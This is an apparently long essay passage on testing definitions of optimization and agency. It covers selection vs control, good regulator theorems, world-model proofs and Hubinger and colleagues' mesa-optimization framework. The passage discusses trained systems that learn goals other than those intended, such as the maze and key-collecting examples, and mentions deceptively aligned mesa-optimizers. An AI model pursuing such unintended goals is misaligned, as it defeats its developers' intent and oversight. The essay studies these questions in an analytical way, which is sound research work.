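Sometimes a definition conflicts with our intuitions because those intuitions are about two different things. No single definition can then satisfy all of them, and failed attempts to find one may be the first sign that we need two concepts.

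Carnap found such a case in the idea of evidence confirming a hypothesis. Carl Hempel had noticed in 1945 that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Suppose we roll a die and get an even number. Evidence seems to confirm any claim that implies it, so the roll confirms "the number is even and it will snow tomorrow". Evidence that confirms a claim also seems to confirm whatever follows from the claim, so the roll confirms that it will snow tomorrow, even though the two are unrelated.

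As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Carnap separated two meanings of "confirms", making a claim likely and making it more likely than it was before. The roll raises the probability of the combined claim from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, so it confirms the claim in the second sense but hardly in the first. The principle that evidence confirming a claim also confirms whatever follows from it holds only in the first sense, since anything that follows from a likely claim is at least as likely. It fails in the second sense because the roll leaves the chance of snow at 1 in 10. This distinction meets Strawson's demand because it identifies the faulty step and explains why each step looked sound.

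Abram Demski proposed a similar split for optimization in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process can try many options, learn how good each one is, and output the best it has found. For example, a program may test thousands of antenna designs before anybody builds one. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to correct its course, but it can't go back and try another path.

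Yudkowsky's optimization power is easier to apply to selection than to control. If the program picks the best of 1,024 designs, it scores 10 bits, and we can inspect the list of alternatives. For the missile, we have to imagine the alternatives. Suppose it would hit the target once in 32 launches with its fins locked, and once in 1,024 launches with its fins moving at random. A hit then scores 5 bits against the first baseline and 10 against the second. Demski calls the situation "fairly objective" for selection and "very subjective" for control. Even for selection, though, the score depends on how somebody wrote the list, as it did for the parcel robot.

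The two processes often occur together. A chess program, for example, searches for each move but can't take it back once it's played. We can therefore judge the program both by how well it searches and by how well it plays, and these judgments may differ. A navigation program might find the fastest of a million routes on its map and still send the driver to a bridge that closed last year. Demski regards mixing up the two processes as confusing the map with the territory.

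The distinction also helps with the ambiguity Maxwell noticed. "Training optimizes for X, so the trained system optimizes for X" sounds reasonable because both halves use the same verb. If we separate the two senses, it becomes "Training selects a system that scored well on X, so the system steers the world toward X," and the second half no longer seems to follow.

Demski could not find an exact rule for separating selection from control. Perfect information about how good an option is doesn't distinguish them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He also considered a rule based on whether earlier choices affect later ones, but it fails for a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds. Pulling a lever doesn't change how good any machine is, but it costs money, so Demski still counts the problem as control.

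Demski preferred to distinguish selection from control by asking whether only the final result matters, as in selection, or every result along the way does, as in control. By that rule, however, natural selection looks like control, since each animal's life and death counts. He came to suspect that selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system, though he said he was probably still somewhat confused.

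One reader thought the difference between a system's internal structure and its outward behavior mattered more than Demski's exact categories. This distinction would also help with AlphaGo. The program steers the game toward a win with or without its search, but only the version with search compares many continuations. We can describe this difference without first deciding which version is doing "real" optimization.

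Splitting a concept in two can also be a way to excuse a failed definition. Suppose someone's definition fails on the chess guard, and they reply that the guard shows only "apparent optimization", while the definition was about "true optimization". If "apparent" just means that the definition gives the wrong answer, they have named the exceptions without explaining them. The split is useful only if each new concept has a rule that we can apply without consulting the old definition.

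### When the answer depends on a frame

A definition may also seem to fail because it gives the same system different scores under different descriptions. Sometimes the question always depended on a description that nobody had mentioned. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that questions about agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, are of this kind.

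Abel and colleagues start from four conditions for agency. The system needs a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. It must be the source of its own actions, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. It must have a goal, and it must adapt its behavior to pursue that goal. They claim that checking each condition requires a further choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

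A thermostat illustrates most of the choices. We can draw its boundary around the switch on the wall or include the heater. If it is broken and always sets the room to 20 degrees, we can still say that its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, unless we have a rule for excluding trivial goals. A working thermostat seems to adapt because it does different things at different temperatures, but its rule never changes, so it doesn't adapt if we count only changes to the rule. The treatment of the source of action relies on earlier work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues on finding agents in causal models, where the answer depends on which variables the model contains.

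These examples make a good case that people need to state such choices, but they don't show that the choices are all equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain a system. A frame that gives a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock predicts nothing we didn't already know. Abel and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet defined reference frames mathematically or proved their main claim.

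Velocity is a useful comparison because it depends on a frame of reference but is still well defined. Suppose a woman walks forward at 1 meter per second along a train moving at 30. Her velocity is 1 relative to the train, 31 relative to the platform, and −4 relative to a car driving alongside at 35. Each frame gives one answer, and at ordinary speeds we can convert between them by subtraction. Some facts are the same in every frame. If she is walking toward a friend seated 10 meters away, everybody agrees that she will reach him in 10 seconds.

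Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can list the choices behind their answers, but they don't yet have a general rule for converting one answer into the other, and nobody has said which facts about agency hold in every frame. With optimization power, by contrast, we can calculate the parcel robot's score against either of two baselines if we know the default probabilities for both. For a given ranking of outcomes, changing the baseline never makes a better outcome score lower than a worse one.

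We learn very little from a claim that something is an agent in *some* frame, because almost anything may be, just as everything is moving relative to something and any behavior maximizes some utility function. The frame must therefore be part of the claim, and we should choose it before we see the score. Someone who defends a definition by naming a frame only after a counterexample appears may be picking whichever frame gives the desired answer.

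### A rule for overruling intuition

We should let a definition overrule an intuition about a particular case only if its defenders can do two things. First, they must explain why the intuition goes wrong in that case, using reasons that someone who rejects the definition can check. Second, they must name something useful for the purpose we wrote down beforehand that the new answer lets us do and the old answer prevented or made harder.

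The whale passes both parts. We can explain that whales look like fish because they live in water and have a similar shape, and anyone can check that they breathe air and nurse their young. Someone who classifies a whale with the cod will expect it to have gills. The metal spoon passes too, since we can explain why it feels cold and predict from its temperature that it won't cool the wooden spoon lying next to it.

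If the defenders can do only one of these things, it is usually better to keep both concepts and give them different names. The botanist's definition of "berry" is useful in botany, but we have no reason to tell cooks that they are wrong to call strawberries berries. Flint did something similar when he reserved the name "optimizing system" for his own narrower concept.

If they can do neither, we should trust the intuition over the definition. Suppose we want a definition that warns us when a system will act against people who interfere with it. Flint's definition groups the chess guard with the bottle cap, because neither restores its target after losing it. They do have that in common, but it doesn't explain why we would be wrong to think the guard is optimizing. A burglar who relied on the definition would also expect the guard to do nothing until he had touched a piece.

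## Asking whether the definition settles an open question

A definition can agree with every judgment in the record without helping us learn anything new. The next check is therefore whether it has helped anyone answer a question. Cantor's definition passes because he used it to prove that some infinities are larger than others. Galileo had ruled out the question of whether one infinity could be larger than another.

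Supporters of a definition often point to a theorem as evidence of this kind of progress, but theorems are cheap. Even the empty score Opt(*s*) has one. A theorem settles an open question only if it meets three conditions:

- People could ask the question before the definition existed, in words that don't depend on it.
- The answer could have gone either way, so a well-informed person might have bet on the wrong one.
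- The assumptions don't already contain the answer.

The last condition needs care because the assumptions of any valid proof imply its conclusion. The test is whether someone who doubts the conclusion could still accept the assumptions. Suppose we define an optimizer as a system that compares future outcomes, then prove that all optimizers look ahead. Anyone who doubts the conclusion will reject the definition. But someone could accept Cantor's definition while expecting that the members of any two infinite collections can be paired one to one, and they would change their mind after following the proof.

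It helps to check where in the proof the most important word in the theorem's conclusion first appears. If it appears only in the last line, as a new name for something that could be described more plainly, the theorem may be much weaker than it sounds.

### Logical induction

Soares offered logical induction as an example of MIRI's progress. It addresses uncertainty about mathematical facts. For example, nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so it seems reasonable to give it a one in ten chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the standard rules give probability 1 to everything that follows from what we accept. The probability must therefore be 0 or 1, which doesn't help someone who can't do the calculation. People had made partial proposals, but nobody could write down a general method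 for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI wrote one down. They treated probabilities as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The prices are acceptable if no trader who follows an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that, for one digit of π after another, the market prices a share in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could sell a share each time, pay out on about one in ten, and gain 20 cents per sale on average. To prevent this, the price must approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces acceptable prices, and proved that such prices converge to limits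 that obey the ordinary laws of probability.

This meets all three conditions. Mathematicians were calling conjectures "probably true" long before 2016, so people could already ask whether a method could make sense of such statements. It wasn't obvious that one program could withstand every efficient trader. The requirement is only about profits, so someone could accept it without already agreeing that the prices would settle.

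Soares said that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but "not a full answer" to how such reasoning works. This seems right. The main guarantees concern the long run and the algorithm is far too slow to use, so a mathematician can't rely on the theory to decide how confident to be in a particular conjecture today.

### The good regulator theorem

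Engineers who want to control something complicated, such as the traffic around an airport, often begin by building a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that this step is necessary. They thought the brain must therefore learn by forming models of its environment, and that the result could be the basis for a "theoretical neurology". Whether control requires a model was already an open question before the paper.

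In the proof, a system's state, such as the weather, has constant probabilities. The regulator sees the state and acts, and the state and the action together determine an outcome, such as the temperature of a room. The best regulator is the one that minimizes the *entropy* of the outcome. Entropy is the average number of bits we need to report the outcome, so it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

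Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot. A controller cools the room in hot weather and does nothing in mild weather, and the room is at 20 degrees either way. In cold weather it tosses a coin. If it heats the room, the temperature is again 20 degrees, but if it does nothing, the temperature is 10. The room is then at 20 degrees five times in six, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the controller always heats the room in cold weather, the entropy falls to zero. (The numbers come from an example in Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).)

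The main step of the proof generalizes this example. If one state sometimes leads to two different outcomes, the regulator can lower the entropy by always choosing whichever outcome is more common overall. So under the best regulator, each state leads to only one outcome. The regulator might still choose at random between two actions with the same effect, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state with the same action, so its action is a function of the state, and they call this function a model.

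A closed shutter is a model in this sense. Suppose it keeps the floor of a shed dry in rain, snow and wind. The outcome is always the same, so the entropy is zero. The shutter stays closed in all weather, so its response is a function of the weather but reveals nothing about it. Conant and Ashby write in their summary that the regulator will be "isomorphic" with the system, which would mean that the two correspond part by part, but their proof doesn't establish this. Low entropy also needn't be desirable. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit.

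Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They started with a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, then considered relief maps with exaggerated mountains, then subway maps. They admitted that one might seem able to "make practically any assertion one likes" and then make it true by adjusting the definitions, but they believed that their own definition picked out a case worth stating.

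But an engineer who wonders whether to build a model of an airport isn't asking whether to respond to the same situation in the same way. The theorem fails the test because the conclusion stated in the title comes from the definitions of "model" and "simplest". The remaining result, that the best regulator lets each state lead to only one outcome, is a correct but modest fact about entropy.

### Wentworth's repair

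Wentworth thought the title and summary of the original good regulator paper might be the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he criticized the paper's definition of a model and its assumption that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which means the regulator doesn't have to work anything out.

He first considered a regulator that has only some evidence about the state and wants to maximize expected utility. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities for the state, the regulator faces the same decision problem with either one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds to both the same way. It acts as if it had calculated the probabilities and thrown away the evidence, but it may never have calculated them.

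Wentworth made the information arrive in two parts in order to reach a conclusion about what happens inside the regulator. Suppose a woman hears a weather report in the evening and writes herself a note, because she will have forgotten the report by morning. In the morning she is offered a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and she has only the note and the price to help her decide whether to buy it. Two of the four possible reports imply a 20% chance of rain, and the other two imply 60% and 80%.

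If the ticket always costs 50 cents, the note only needs to contain "buy" or "don't buy". If it may also cost 70 cents, then at that price she should buy it when the chance of rain is 80% and refuse it when the chance is 60%, so the note must distinguish those two reports. If it can cost any amount, the note must distinguish every pair of reports that imply different chances. If she wants to write as little as possible, she won't distinguish the two reports that both imply 20%. The shortest adequate note therefore records the chance of rain and nothing else about the report.

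Wentworth's proof follows the same two steps. He assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, has to store information before its task is specified, and stores as little as it can. He also assumes that the possible tasks vary enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task calls for different decisions. It follows that the regulator's memory is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the evidence. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model.

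The repaired theorem relies heavily on its assumption that the tasks vary, which we can check without looking inside the regulator, whereas its conclusion is about the regulator's memory. The assumption can also be false, as it is when every ticket costs 50 cents. So the assumption doesn't contain the answer, though a skeptic might say it does. The repaired theorem therefore passes the test, but only for regulators that satisfy very demanding conditions.

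One reader took the theorem to support the claim that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments. But the theorem assumes a system that makes perfect decisions and stores as little as possible, and real networks do neither. Part of the result still holds without the limit on storage. If the woman keeps a recording of the entire report, she has more than a model of the weather, but she can still work out the chance of rain from the recording.

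Wentworth wasn't sure whether his result about imperfect evidence would also hold for a regulator that minimizes entropy. That case is harder because entropy depends on all the outcomes together, so the best response to one piece of evidence may depend on the responses to others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version of his result for this case. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, point out that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They conclude that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't extend easily beyond its original setting, and develop a similar idea in a different way.

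### Utility as description length

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects goals with codes. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter "e". If an outcome has probability *q*, its ideal description is −log₂ *q* bits long.

Suppose we have a utility function *u* over finitely many outcomes. We can invent a probability distribution that makes better outcomes more likely:

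*q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of 2^*u*(*x*) over all the outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description length of *x* is then

−log₂ *q*(*x*) = log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*)

Each extra unit of utility makes the description one bit shorter. Since log₂ *Z* is the same for every outcome, the plan with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected description. To get a utility function from a distribution *q*, we set *u*(*x*) = log₂ *q*(*x*).

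With utilities of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 0 for nothing, raising two to each utility gives 8, 4 and 1, and their sum, *Z*, is 13. The descriptions are about 0.7, 1.7 and 3.7 bits long. Getting coffee for sure has a utility of 2 and a description length of 1.7. A coin toss between tea and nothing has an expected utility of 1.5 and an expected description length of 2.2. Utility and length add up to 3.7 in both cases.

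The equivalence is correct but doesn't settle an open question. Nobody had been puzzled about whether someone who maximizes expected utility also minimizes some description length, and the answer had to be yes because we built the code from the utility function. The code also depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary, as noted earlier.

Wentworth hoped that the translation would give utility functions more meaning by letting us interpret an agent as making the world look like the distribution *q*. Expected description length is the entropy of the outcomes plus a measure of how far their distribution is from *q*. Someone who always gets tea has an expected length of 0.7 bits, compared with 1.2 bits for someone whose drinks follow *q* exactly, with tea only 62% of the time. Maximizing utility means minimizing this length, so the person who maximizes utility has tea every time instead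 of making their drinks look like *q*.

Wentworth's solution is to add details to the description of the world until the entropy is the same for every plan. For example, we could include the result of a lottery draw that happens whether or not anyone uses it to choose a drink. In this larger description, always having tea comes closest to the target, because the target now also requires the drink to have nothing to do with the draw, which rules out using the draw to imitate *q*. The interpretation is consistent, but "making the world look like *q*" no longer means what it seems to mean.

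Readers raised two other difficulties in the comments on Wentworth's post. One came from localdeity, who imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and a person who hates a randomly chosen quarter of its states and likes the rest. Guaranteeing a state the person likes only reduces the 100 bits to about 99.6, even though it gives the person everything they want. So a large improvement in utility doesn't require restricting the world to a small set of states.

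Daniel Kokotajlo asked about utilities with no upper limit. If every extra paperclip is worth one unit and there is no limit on their number, *Z* is infinite and every description is infinitely long. Wentworth replied that we can still compare the descriptions, since each extra paperclip shortens them by one bit. This works, but the differences in length are just the original differences in utility.

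An exact translation can still lead to progress, even when it doesn't answer the question by itself. The ancient Greeks wanted to construct a cube with twice the volume of a given cube, using only a straightedge and compass. Coordinates later let mathematicians translate such constructions into equations, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel used algebra on those equations to prove that this construction is impossible.

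Wentworth hoped his translation would similarly lead to new theorems about consistent choice and to connections with thermodynamics. According to a commenter, Thomas Kwa, the series that includes the post ultimately aimed to prove that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very likely contains a model of the world and a search process. Wentworth had not yet proved this, and Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof or disproof. Such a theorem would easily pass the test, because it would let us infer how a system works from what it does. The equivalence is an exact relabeling unless somebody uses it to prove something of this kind.

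### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can arise without an internal representation of it. Other researchers think flexible behavior requires an internal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, tried to settle the dispute with a proof.

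The answer depends on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for learned simulators, video generators and several other things. Richens and colleagues mean a set of numbers that approximate the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. These numbers are enough to simulate the environment, and a closed shutter provides far less.

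They assume that the environment has finitely many states and constant probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and never acts at random. We can give it goals with several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between two such goals. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal of up to *n* steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, a competent agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

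The main step of the proof is to learn the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot has a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We don't know this figure, but we can give the robot the goal of pressing a green or a red button and then pushing the door ten times. If it presses green, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times. If it presses red, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. The buttons only commit the robot to a prediction.

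When *k* is 6, green succeeds only 35% of the time, so red is the best choice. When *k* is 7, green succeeds 62% of the time and becomes the best choice. If we see the robot switch from red to green at 7, we can infer that the door opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, we could narrow this range to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

The robot doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it needs only half the best possible chance of success. It may then press either button when *k* is 6 or 7, because the worse choice still has more than half the chance of the better one. But when *k* is 5 or 8, the worse choice has only a 15% chance against 85%, so the robot must choose correctly. We learn less from this robot, but we still learn something. In general, if the true probability is *p*, Richens and colleagues prove that we can estimate it with an error of at most

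√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *n* is 101 and δ is 0.2, the error for the sticky door is at most about 0.07. For an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts, the error is at most 0.005, which is five times the accident's probability. So an agent can be competent by this standard and know almost nothing about rare events.

The result might easily have been different, since Richens and colleagues also prove that no such method can recover the probabilities at all for agents whose goals concern only the next moment. For example, a robot choosing the better of two doors needs to know only which one opens more often, so it makes the same choice whether the doors open 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

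They also tried a version of their method on agents they trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

### Objections to the world-model theorem

A skeptic could object that the goals in the proof are disguised questions about probabilities. For example, asking the robot to bet on whether the door will open more than seven times is almost the same as asking for the probability. A robot that is excellent at cooking and cleaning may never have to make such a choice. This seriously limits the claim that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, because that claim also requires general agents to be good at goals of this kind. Richens and colleagues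 partly answer the objection by noting that the proof uses only a small selection of goals, and that other selections would probably work too.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found a simpler choice to offer the robot, between making the door open several times in a row and making it fail several times in a row. With our door, three openings in a row have a 34% chance, one failure has a 30% chance, and four openings in a row have a 24% chance. The best robot will therefore prefer three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. These two preferences show that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time. The goals look a little more natural, although they are still bets on the door.

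Cifuentes also allowed agents to act at random, as long as their chance of success is more than half the best possible. This limit is necessary for the proof because a robot that chooses a button by coin toss always gets at least half the best possible chance, even though its choice gives us no information about the door.

His theorem covers agents that can't see their surroundings. A blindfolded robot can press a button and then wander at random, since it will eventually push the door often enough. Only the first choice requires any knowledge. The goals are about the real door, so the robot can achieve one without realizing it. Cifuentes acknowledges that the robot wouldn't need to know its environment if the goals concerned only what it observes, and that the theorem might also fail if the robot had to hurry.

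Another objection concerns the word "contain". Richens and colleagues prove that we can extract the probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores them in a recognizable form or uses them to plan. A huge table listing the right button for every goal would satisfy the theorem. The researchers say so, and make no claim about what the agent "knows". The theorem shows that a sufficiently competent agent's behavior includes the information in a world model, but Brooks could still deny that the agent consults anything like a map.

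The assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other also excludes irreversible events. A robot that has broken a vase can't return to a world where the vase is whole. The proof relies on repeated attempts, so it can't show that an agent must have learned how likely it is to cause irreversible damage.

Richens and Everitt had proved a related theorem in 2024. According to the 2025 paper, it shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, one that represents what affects what. Suppose a gauge and a warning light on a machine always change together. A robot that only has to achieve new goals on the same machine can manage with the probabilities of each combination. If somebody might cut the wire between them, the robot also needs to know whether the gauge controls the light or the light controls the gauge.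 Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Before these proofs, it would have been hard to say exactly what the difference was.

### Which results pass

| Result | Could people ask the question before? | Could the answer have gone either way? | Do the assumptions leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
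| Conant and Ashby's theorem | Yes | Yes | No, because any function counts as a model |
| Wentworth's repair | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the assumption about varied tasks is close to the conclusion |
| Utility as description length | Hardly | No | No, because the code comes from the utility function |
| Richens and colleagues' theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for agents that are good at long either-or goals |

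The results that pass support narrower claims than people tend to remember. Before using a theorem as evidence for a definition, a reader should write out what it proves without the disputed word. Conant and Ashby's theorem becomes "among regulators with the least varied outcomes, the simplest always responds to the same state in the same way". An engineer can't use that to decide whether to build a model. Richens and colleagues' theorem becomes "if an agent does nearly as well as possible on long either-or goals, we can work out from its choices how its environment behaves". Someone who agreed with Brooks could still have found this result surprising.

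## Asking whether other people can use the definition

A definition may help its author prove theorems and still be useless to everyone else. In an unclear case, the author can fall back on the intuition behind the formula, often without noticing, while other people have only the formula. If they reach the author's answers without help, those answers probably come from the definition.

Soares used Faraday and Maxwell to illustrate how understanding passes from one person to another. In 1846 Faraday speculated that light might be a vibration in lines of force, but he couldn't calculate how fast it would travel. Maxwell later calculated the speed from laboratory electrical measurements, and his answer was close to the measured speed of light. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz, who had never worked with Maxwell, produced and detected the radio waves that Maxwell's theory had predicted.

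Soares simplifies a little when he says that Maxwell expressed Faraday's intuitions in three lines. Maxwell published twenty equations in 1865, and Oliver Heaviside later condensed them into the four that students now learn. The fuller history makes the example better, because Heaviside, a self-taught former telegraph operator, was able to take up Maxwell's theory and improve it.

### Two ways to test transfer

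We can test whether readers agree on new cases. Suppose two people read a definition, separately decide which of twenty unfamiliar systems are optimizers, and agree on sixteen. If each calls half the systems optimizers, we would expect them to agree on about ten by chance, so sixteen is fairly good. But if each calls eighteen systems optimizers, they can agree on sixteen without agreeing on any of the systems to exclude.

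Statisticians correct for chance agreement with measures such as *Cohen's kappa*, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 0.6 for the readers who split the systems evenly and slightly below zero for the readers who exclude almost nothing.

Readers may agree because of intuitions they already had, so we also need a comparison. Another pair could classify the same systems with only the word "optimizer" and a few examples. If they agree just as often, the definition has not improved agreement. The empty score Opt(*s*) would fail this test because its readers have to guess the scores.

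Readers can agree on how to apply a definition even if it is useless. If we define an optimizer as anything that weighs less than a ton, readers with a scale will agree on which things are optimizers. So we should also ask whether the definition lets readers do something they couldn't do before, such as predict a failure, design an experiment or find a mistake in somebody's argument.

A definition's popularity can't replace these tests. Molière's doctors all knew how to use the phrase "dormitive virtue" without being able to do anything new with it.

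### Optimizers that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed a definition that many other people have tried to use. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Two systems can therefore behave identically even though only one of them is an optimizer.

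This definition gives clear answers in several difficult cases. A thermostat and a ball in a bowl don't compare options, so neither is an optimizer. The AI that guards a chess set is an optimizer if it searches for the best way to outwit burglars, so this definition, unlike Flint's, distinguishes it from a bottle cap. The program that finds the lowest point of a curve in one pass is not an optimizer, because it uses algebra instead of comparing options.

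Hubinger and colleagues used the definition to describe the problem that Soares had struggled to state seven months earlier. They call the training process the *base optimizer* and its target the *base objective*. If training produces a network that itself searches, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" comes from the Greek for "below"), and the target of its search is its *mesa-objective*. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* is that of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

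A researcher can use these terms to design an experiment that someone who has never spoken to Hubinger and colleagues could run and interpret. They imagine training a system to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish the two goals. We then put the system in mazes with blue doors and red objects. If it reaches the door in 95 mazes out of 100, it has probably learned the intended goal. If it reaches a red object in 95, it still navigates well but has learned a different goal. If it wanders about, it has lost the ability to navigate as well.

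### Cases on which readers disagree

The definition does much worse on agreement. Hubinger and colleagues and the forum reference page *Mesa-Optimization* both present humans as a main example of mesa-optimizers. But some critics concluded that the definition excludes humans, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly stores an objective function that we then try to maximize.

Natural selection raises a similar difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a base optimizer but warn that the analogy wouldn't hold up under close scrutiny. Selection does search through many variants, but nothing in nature contains an explicit formula for reproductive success.

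Two readers also disagreed about whether GPT-4 is a mesa-optimizer. One argued that it resembles gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an optimizer, because both optimize whatever target somebody supplies. The other replied that gradient descent counts only after somebody has chosen a particular target, such as reducing errors on a set of pictures. By that standard GPT-4 isn't a mesa-optimizer, since its target changes with the prompt. The definition requires an objective but doesn't specify how long the system has to keep it, so both readings are reasonable.

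Researchers have also reported that some networks carry out steps of gradient descent internally while processing their input. One reader pointed out that such a network satisfies the definition almost word for word. Another didn't dispute this but thought the definition didn't capture the danger, because most functions are safe to optimize. The worry was about systems that choose actions for their effects on the world, and a network that fits a curve to numbers doesn't do that.

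Hubinger and colleagues anticipated some of this trouble. They explain in a footnote that their main worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but admit that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the next part of their work, acknowledges that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan's AI safety podcast, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described his own definition as very mechanistic.

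### What people took from the paper

The paper's vocabulary spread widely, and its meaning became looser. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) explained it to general readers. The research group EleutherAI describes mesa-optimization as a network containing the machinery to optimize "or to exhibit agency", which includes networks that don't search.

The looser use may be an improvement. Critics who found the original definition too narrow pointed out that a network can learn the wrong goal without searching for anything. Suppose we reward a small network for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there are ten chests and three keys, so going to the nearest key nearly always helps. We then give it three chests and ten keys. If it keeps collecting keys after it has enough for every chest, it has the same problem as the system that runs to red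 objects. Yet it may be following a simple learned rule, with no list of options and no stored objective.

The critics therefore preferred to describe the problem without mentioning search, as one where a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goal doesn't. In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, one participant argued that "optimization" assumes too much theory, but still wanted to talk about goals before anyone could say exactly what a goal is.

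The maze experiment supports the critics, because we can run it and interpret the result without knowing whether the system searches. The useful part of the paper is the distinction between what training rewards and what the trained system pursues, which doesn't depend on the definition of an optimizer.

The definition also gives researchers something to look for inside a network. Any system has what Hubinger and colleagues call a *behavioral objective*, a goal that its behavior appears to serve, even if a bottle cap's goal is only to act like a bottle cap. A mesa-objective is more definite, because it is the score that an internal search actually uses. If researchers find a search and can read its objective, they may be able to predict what the network will do in untested situations. They can't use this approach if the network has no explicit objective.

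In more recent formal work, researchers have often studied capable agents without first deciding which ones search. Richens and colleagues' 2025 paper on world models and Cifuentes's 2026 extension both judge an agent by how often it achieves its goals. Abel and colleagues' four conditions for agency, also from 2025, don't include search. This isn't strong evidence against the search-based definition, because these researchers had other purposes.

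### Limiting the optimization inside an optimizer

Soares also hoped MIRI's research would help answer questions such as whether we can limit how much optimization takes place within an optimizer, without leaving any loopholes. Suppose an engineer wants a program to search for a good antenna design, and wants a guarantee that it doesn't contain or create a much more powerful search for something else. A usable definition of optimization ought to help her state this guarantee.

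The search-based definition classifies systems as optimizers or non-optimizers but doesn't measure how much they optimize. We could try to measure this by counting the options a system compares. However, the one-pass program finds the best of infinitely many numbers without comparing any. Looking up answers in a table made by an earlier search doesn't require comparing options either, so a program could use such a table to get around a limit on that count.

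Yudkowsky's optimization power does give us a limit. Suppose the engineer's program can affect the world only by printing one of 1,024 messages, and each message leads to a single outcome. If the default is to choose a message uniformly at random, every outcome the program can produce has a default probability of at least 1 in 1,024. The program therefore cannot score more than 10 bits, however clever it is.

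But suppose one of the messages starts another program, which searches through a trillion plans and carries out the best one. If the engineer's program prints this message, it still scores no more than 10 bits, because a random choice would have started the same search one time in 1,024. The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out the search she wanted to prevent. If we changed the default to a world in which the program prints nothing, the plan might have no chance of happening by default. Its score would then be infinite, and the 10-bit limit would no longer hold.

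Flint's definition helps the engineer even less, because it describes a closed system as a whole and gives no way to measure the optimization in one part of it.

She could limit the running time. A program that stops after a million steps can't compare more than a million options one at a time. But this limit restricts the search for antennas as much as any other search, and she can't tell from it how much a clever program could achieve in a million steps.

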